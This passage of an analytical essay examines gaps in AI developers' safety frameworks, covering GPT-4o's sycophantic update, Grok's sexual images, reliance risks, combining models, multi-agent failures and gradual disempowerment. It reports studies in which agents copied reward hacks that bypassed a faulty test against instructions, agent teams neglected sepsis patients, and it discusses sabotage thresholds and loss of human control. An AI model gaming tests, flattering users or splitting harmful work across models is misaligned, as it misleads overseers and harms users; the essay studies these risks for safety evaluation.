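The approach comes from safety engineering, which moved from checking parts in isolation to studying how parts and people interact. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits, whereas work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at factors beyond any specific application. One reason is that a car has a limited set of uses, but the developer of a general model can't study every setting where customers might use it. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the available safety evaluations in October 2023 and found few that covered human interaction or systemic effects.

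### Below the severity bar

Defenders of the safety frameworks can reply that the frameworks aren't meant to cover cases like these. Anthropic reserves its policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI sets its severity threshold at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The GPT-4o update and Grok's images fell far short of both standards, although the images seriously harmed many women and children. Tracking every harm of this size would also leave less time for the largest ones.

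However, a usage policy is a poor substitute in these two cases. Such policies restrict what users may do, and a person who asked GPT-4o for encouragement broke no rule. X professed "zero tolerance" for sexual images of people without their consent while its own product, Grok, was publishing them. Both products needed a review before release. OpenAI has since promised stricter reviews and now treats problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

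The reply also assumes that harms from deployment stay small. For harm to individuals, a rough calculation is:

grave injuries and deaths per year = N × v × r

Here N is the number of users, v is the share who are vulnerable to a particular failure, and r is the chance per year that the failure gravely harms a vulnerable user. If 1% of users are vulnerable, the results are:

| Users | r = 1 in 100,000 | r = 1 in 10,000 | r = 1 in 1,000 |
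|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A model that gravely harms one in 100,000 of its users each year could reach OpenAI's standard of thousands of victims if it had a billion users. With a million users, the same model would gravely harm about ten people a year.

If harm builds up over a year, a developer has time to stop it, and OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within a few days. But almost anyone could notice that model's flattery. A failure that appeared only in conversations with vulnerable people would be much harder to notice. If it caused a thousand grave injuries a year among a billion users, there would be fewer than three a day worldwide, and families and doctors might not connect them with a chatbot.

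Reliance could cause harm much faster. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use different software, and each system fails on average once in 1,000 days. On a typical day about one hospital has a failure, and its neighbors can help. If all of them use the same model and it fails equally often, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 hospitals fail on the same day, about once every three years, and no neighbor can help.

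Ordinary software has already caused failures of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. The damage was well below OpenAI's standard, but it came from software that had no intelligence and had deep access to machines many institutions relied on. A catastrophe is therefore possible in principle without any new AI ability, and it would more plausibly come from reliance combined with access than from a large number of users alone.

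Hospital and aviation regulators know their own industries better than an AI developer does, and they can require a backup system without understanding the model. That is a reason for them to deal with such dangers. But each regulator oversees only one industry, and a developer may be the only organization that knows how many industries depend on the same model.

### Thresholds based on access and reliance

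Anthropic has gone furthest in building deployment context into a threshold. In April 2026, it called its row on misaligned AI "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". The row's conditions, which Anthropic kept when it renamed the row, mostly concern how heavily people rely on a system and what the system can access. They require only a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.

A model can cross this threshold without becoming more capable. If a company lets an existing model train its successors and judge whether they are safe, the model gains access and influence. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used heavily within AI companies, and perhaps later to systems in governments.

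This threshold improves on those that consider only ability, but it would not have applied to either case above. GPT-4o and Grok had little access to sensitive assets, and neither harm involved sabotage. The threshold also would not clearly cover a hospital system that failed by accident. It addresses an unspecified catastrophe, but only one caused by an AI system that acts against the people relying on it.

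Anthropic does not define "highly relied on" or "extensive access" with numbers. It can observe how its own staff use a model, but a customer could connect the model to a critical system without telling Anthropic. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and commits to an additional analysis when it releases a public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. A sharp increase in customers' reliance on an old model would not by itself require an additional analysis.

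### Thresholds based on the number of users

An annex to the EU's AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, including the model's training compute, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission started enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

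For unlisted hazards, counting users has an advantage over testing abilities because it can bring an old or unremarkable model under scrutiny when many people start to use it. But it directly measures only one of the four factors, so 10,000 florists who use a model to write advertisements count the same as 10,000 clinics that use it to check prescriptions.

Another weakness is that a threshold can correctly identify a company that needs to look for dangers but still let the company decide which ones to look for. This happened with X under a different European law, the Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X exceeds that threshold and has to assess the risks of its own services every year. Yet Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although X had built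 it into the platform. She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. One report also rated the spread of sexual images of children as a "low risk item".

Another problem with a threshold set at a fixed number of users is that a popular product is always above it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before, during and after the sycophantic update. A company may learn more from a sudden change in how people use its product. X could have seen the 14-fold rise in Grok's images within days. On January 6 its head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that a surge of traffic had given X the highest engagement in its history, but he didn't mention the images. OpenAI had likewise taken its users' approval as a reason to release the GPT-4o update. Companies collect figures like these mainly to judge whether a product is succeeding, so they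 can mistake a harm that makes the product more popular for a success.

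## Harms from many modest capabilities combined

GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's images each came from a single product, which one company could change. Other harms might come from a combination of AI systems, none of them alarming alone. One person could divide a harmful project among several models that each do part of it well. Many agents working side by side could lead one another into mistakes. Ordinary uses of AI could add up across society and weaken the institutions people depend on. Time horizons, capability indexes and perplexity usually describe one model at a time, so they could show nothing alarming while any of this happened.

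### Several models on one project

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued that testing models one by one is inadequate, because people can misuse a combination of models even when each one is safe. The models they studied are long out of date, but their reasoning applies to any set of models with different strengths. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that teams of agents exploit real software flaws substantially more often than single agents do.

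Models with different strengths can succeed far more often together than any one of them would alone. Suppose a project has five independent steps, all of which must succeed. Each available model succeeds 90% of the time on two of the steps and 30% of the time on the other three, but the models are good at different steps. One model working alone completes the project 0.9² × 0.3³ of the time, or about 2%. If every step goes to a model that is good at it, which takes at least three models, the rate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

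| Who does the work | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One model | 2% |
| Two models with different strengths | 20% |
| Three models that cover every step between them | 59% |
| One model with six attempts at each step | 69% |

No single model's score shows this combined risk. Suppose two of the models are already on the market when another company finishes the third. The company tests its model, finds that it completes the project 2% of the time, and sees no reason for concern. Yet releasing it raises a user's chance of success from 20% with the two older models to 59% with all three. The release also makes the older models more dangerous, even though they haven't changed.

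This weakens the necessity argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it lacks a necessary ability. Each developer could correctly report that its own model lacks something the project requires, even when the models together have everything needed.

The last row of the table suggests that retrying failed steps can sometimes achieve as much as combining models. This assumes that the user can tell when a step has failed and that each new attempt is as likely to work as the first, but often neither is true. For example, GPT-5 failed some tasks near its time horizon every time METR ran them, and a different model might have solved some of those.

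The example probably exaggerates how much models differ in ability. Epoch AI found that models good at one subject are usually good at others, so the strongest model may be the best choice for nearly every step. In that case, testing that model alone would roughly measure what the whole set can do. But models also differ in which requests they refuse, which a general ability score does not measure.

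### Cheating that spreads between agents

Someone has to plan a harmful project that combines models, but many agents working together can produce a bad result that nobody planned.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking passes from one agent to another. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the faulty test.

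Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, in which an automatic check had marked each one as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents still cheated after earlier cheats were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw one in the record also cheated. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

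To test how far one cheat could spread, Vaid planted a cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Vaid counts 20,111 agents across the 17 experiments, counting some of them once for every round they worked. The evidence is narrower than that number suggests, because about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and when Vaid tried a second problem in the large networks, no agent cheated.

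Part of the effect was also unrelated to teamwork. A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so a careful test of a single agent could have found that weakness.

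General ability was a poor predictor of which models would copy a cheat. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1, an old model, raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and the much newer GPT-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions against ranking companies from these results, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

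Cheating also made the agents look more capable, since their code passed the tests. A developer that used those tests to measure the team's ability would have seen the team's score rise as the cheating spread.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

A team of agents can also do harm while each agent follows its instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

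No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the test data had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The result therefore showed how the agents had traded lives against money.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases that was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. That is equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance the number of views against the amount of misinformation:

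| Model | Team's shortfall in safety, sepsis | Team's shortfall in safety, news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12–17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12–17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12–17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12–17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. Someone who had tested only the news recommender would have judged Mythos Preview the safest model to use in a team. A general ability score would not have predicted both gaps, because the gap grew with ability only on the sepsis task.

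The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, and to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender. An AI model identified the behaviors from transcripts and had to support its judgments with quotations. It was also given each run's outcome, which may have influenced those judgments.

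Developers usually want a programming agent to keep to its own part of the project, since an agent that rewrites others' work can cause trouble too. The researchers therefore tried changing the team. Neither asking agents to review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

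### One agent for each person

A manager can appoint a safety lead for a team it controls, but often each agent works for a different person and nobody is in charge. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. Here are the average results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

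| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, which involved group meal orders and bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

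The teams failed for different reasons. When researchers shared a computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed it before reading them.

The comparison somewhat favors the single agent, because it receives everyone's requests directly. But missing information does not explain every failure. In clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 agent handling the case had all the relevant facts in 57% of the failures and still did not book the patient in time.

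Most of these problems were fixable. With clearer instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams reached 95%, well above the single agent. When agents had to read their messages before placing an order, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without that requirement. But these remedies require someone with authority over the shared calendar or ordering system. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own do not always have a team lead available.

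None of these experiments came close to a catastrophe, but they make it less safe to assume that a group of agents will behave like the single agent a developer tested. An unlisted hazard could be a failure of coordination among models that each passed every test.

### Gradual disempowerment

Harm could also build up across millions of separate decisions to use AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that seizes power. Their argument has six steps:

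1. The economy, culture and governments serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will have less influence over the institutions.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
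5. The institutions affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift away from human interests together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may struggle even to survive.

The argument depends most on the third step. Labor has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and Kulveit and colleagues think this is a large part of why the economy produces what people want. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on revenue such as oil, depends less on its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. But Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one, so popular control can survive when a state depends less on its citizens. Pensioners also keep a good deal of political influence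 after they stop working. A defender of the argument can reply that both examples come from societies where the state still needs people's work, and no society has yet done without it.

Governments can correct companies by regulating them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades shaping public policy. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people who lost their jobs would still have money, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

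Another objection is that the owners of AI systems would still hold power. This power would be seriously concentrated, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Owners would also have strong reasons to stop their AI systems from doing something the owners hated. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult. A company that insisted on close human oversight might lose business to one that did not, even if the owners of both would prefer to keep people in charge.

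The main disagreement is over whether people could escape that trap. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the paper argues that people might fail to cooperate even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative. The commenter is unsure, and says it depends on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The experiments by Paliskara and colleagues offer a little evidence for the pessimistic answer, since agents working for different users did worse than one agent working for all of them. But better rules closed several of the gaps, which gives some hope.

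### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a path that builds up slowly but ends abruptly. She contrasts it with the more familiar "decisive" scenario, in which a single superintelligent system causes a catastrophe. Her argument runs:

1. Many different AI systems cause limited damage in particular areas, such as fraud, surveillance or unemployment.
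2. The economy, politics and the military are closely connected, so the damage spreads and its effects reinforce each other.
3. As the damage accumulates, society becomes less able to repair itself.
4. Eventually an event that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have already weakened many countries. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and local conflicts grow into wars. OpenAI and Google already list the trigger, AI-driven cyberattacks, as a hazard. Better defenses against cyberattacks might prevent this collapse, but the weakened countries would remain vulnerable to other triggers.

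Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports her claim that damage can spread, but it is weaker support for the claim that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered from the pandemic.

She also answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She thinks the complexity makes the theory more realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring. That is a fair reason to try, but it doesn't show that monitoring would work. She acknowledges that researchers still have to find warning signs that a society is close to collapse.

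Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, when history suggests that people would organize and fight back. This is somewhat unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But he is right that neither paper shows resistance would be too weak. He also thinks the conflict over AI could itself be one of the most serious disruptions.

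A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose AI adds an amount of damage, a, to society each year, and society repairs a share, r, of the damage left from the year before:

next year's damage = (1 − r) × this year's damage + a

If the new damage each year (a) and the repair rate (r) stay the same, total damage levels off at a / r. With 5 units of new damage a year and a repair rate of 25%, it levels off at 20 units. If the repair rate then falls to 5%, the total climbs towards 100 and passes 60 after 14 years, even though AI causes no more new damage each year than before. Kasirzadeh fears that r will fall, while Jedlička expects people to respond in ways that could raise it. Tests of AI models might help estimate a, but r depends on courts, elections, unions and public trust.

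### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion

The last of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk is that its harm be instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow harm meets this criterion if it is irremediable. Gradual disempowerment would not be instantaneous, but Kulveit and colleagues describe the final loss of influence as effectively irreversible. Kasirzadeh's scenario could meet both conditions, because it ends in a sudden collapse from which society can't recover.

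The early stages would not meet the criterion, since people could still reverse them. OpenAI could act early anyway, because the criterion concerns the eventual outcome, and OpenAI could judge in advance that it would be permanent. That judgment would assume that society would fail to repair the damage itself, which Jedlička disputes.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is a bigger obstacle, because it calls for tests of what models can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. If they are right, two societies using equally capable models could face very different risks of disempowerment, depending on how much authority each had handed over. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a process without a single responsible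 agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen in society, after developers have released their models.

### Testing whole systems

Defenders of broad categories can reasonably reply to much of this that developers should evaluate whole systems. Measures of a company's rate of progress already cover whole systems, since they rise whether one brilliant model or a hundred ordinary ones sped up the research. Developers could also test the autonomy of a team of agents or the general ability of several models used together.

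This works best for interacting agents, because testers can set up a team and watch it. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see each other's graded work. Srinivasan and colleagues have released software for running experiments on teams, and Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark. Such tests take a lot of compute, since running those 74 scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Testers would also have to examine how the agents behave, not just how much they achieve, or a team that cheats could appear to have improved. Even then, the opposite results for Mythos Preview on sepsis and news suggest that a developer can't safely assume that one team's results will hold for a different team that a customer might build.

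The reply only partly works when one person combines several models. If the hazard is on a list, testers can break it into steps and find the best available model for each. In the five-step example, they would find the 59% chance of success. They can't do this for an unlisted hazard, because they don't know the steps. They could still give combinations of models a general test and see how far the joint score exceeds that of the best single model. But 20 models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a developer can't test its model with one that a competitor hasn't released yet.

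Testing a larger AI system would not detect gradual disempowerment or accumulative risk, because society is the system that might fail. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking statistics such as AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Governments could collect this data without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. They would need it because, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, the economy could grow quickly and appear to thrive while people were losing control of it.
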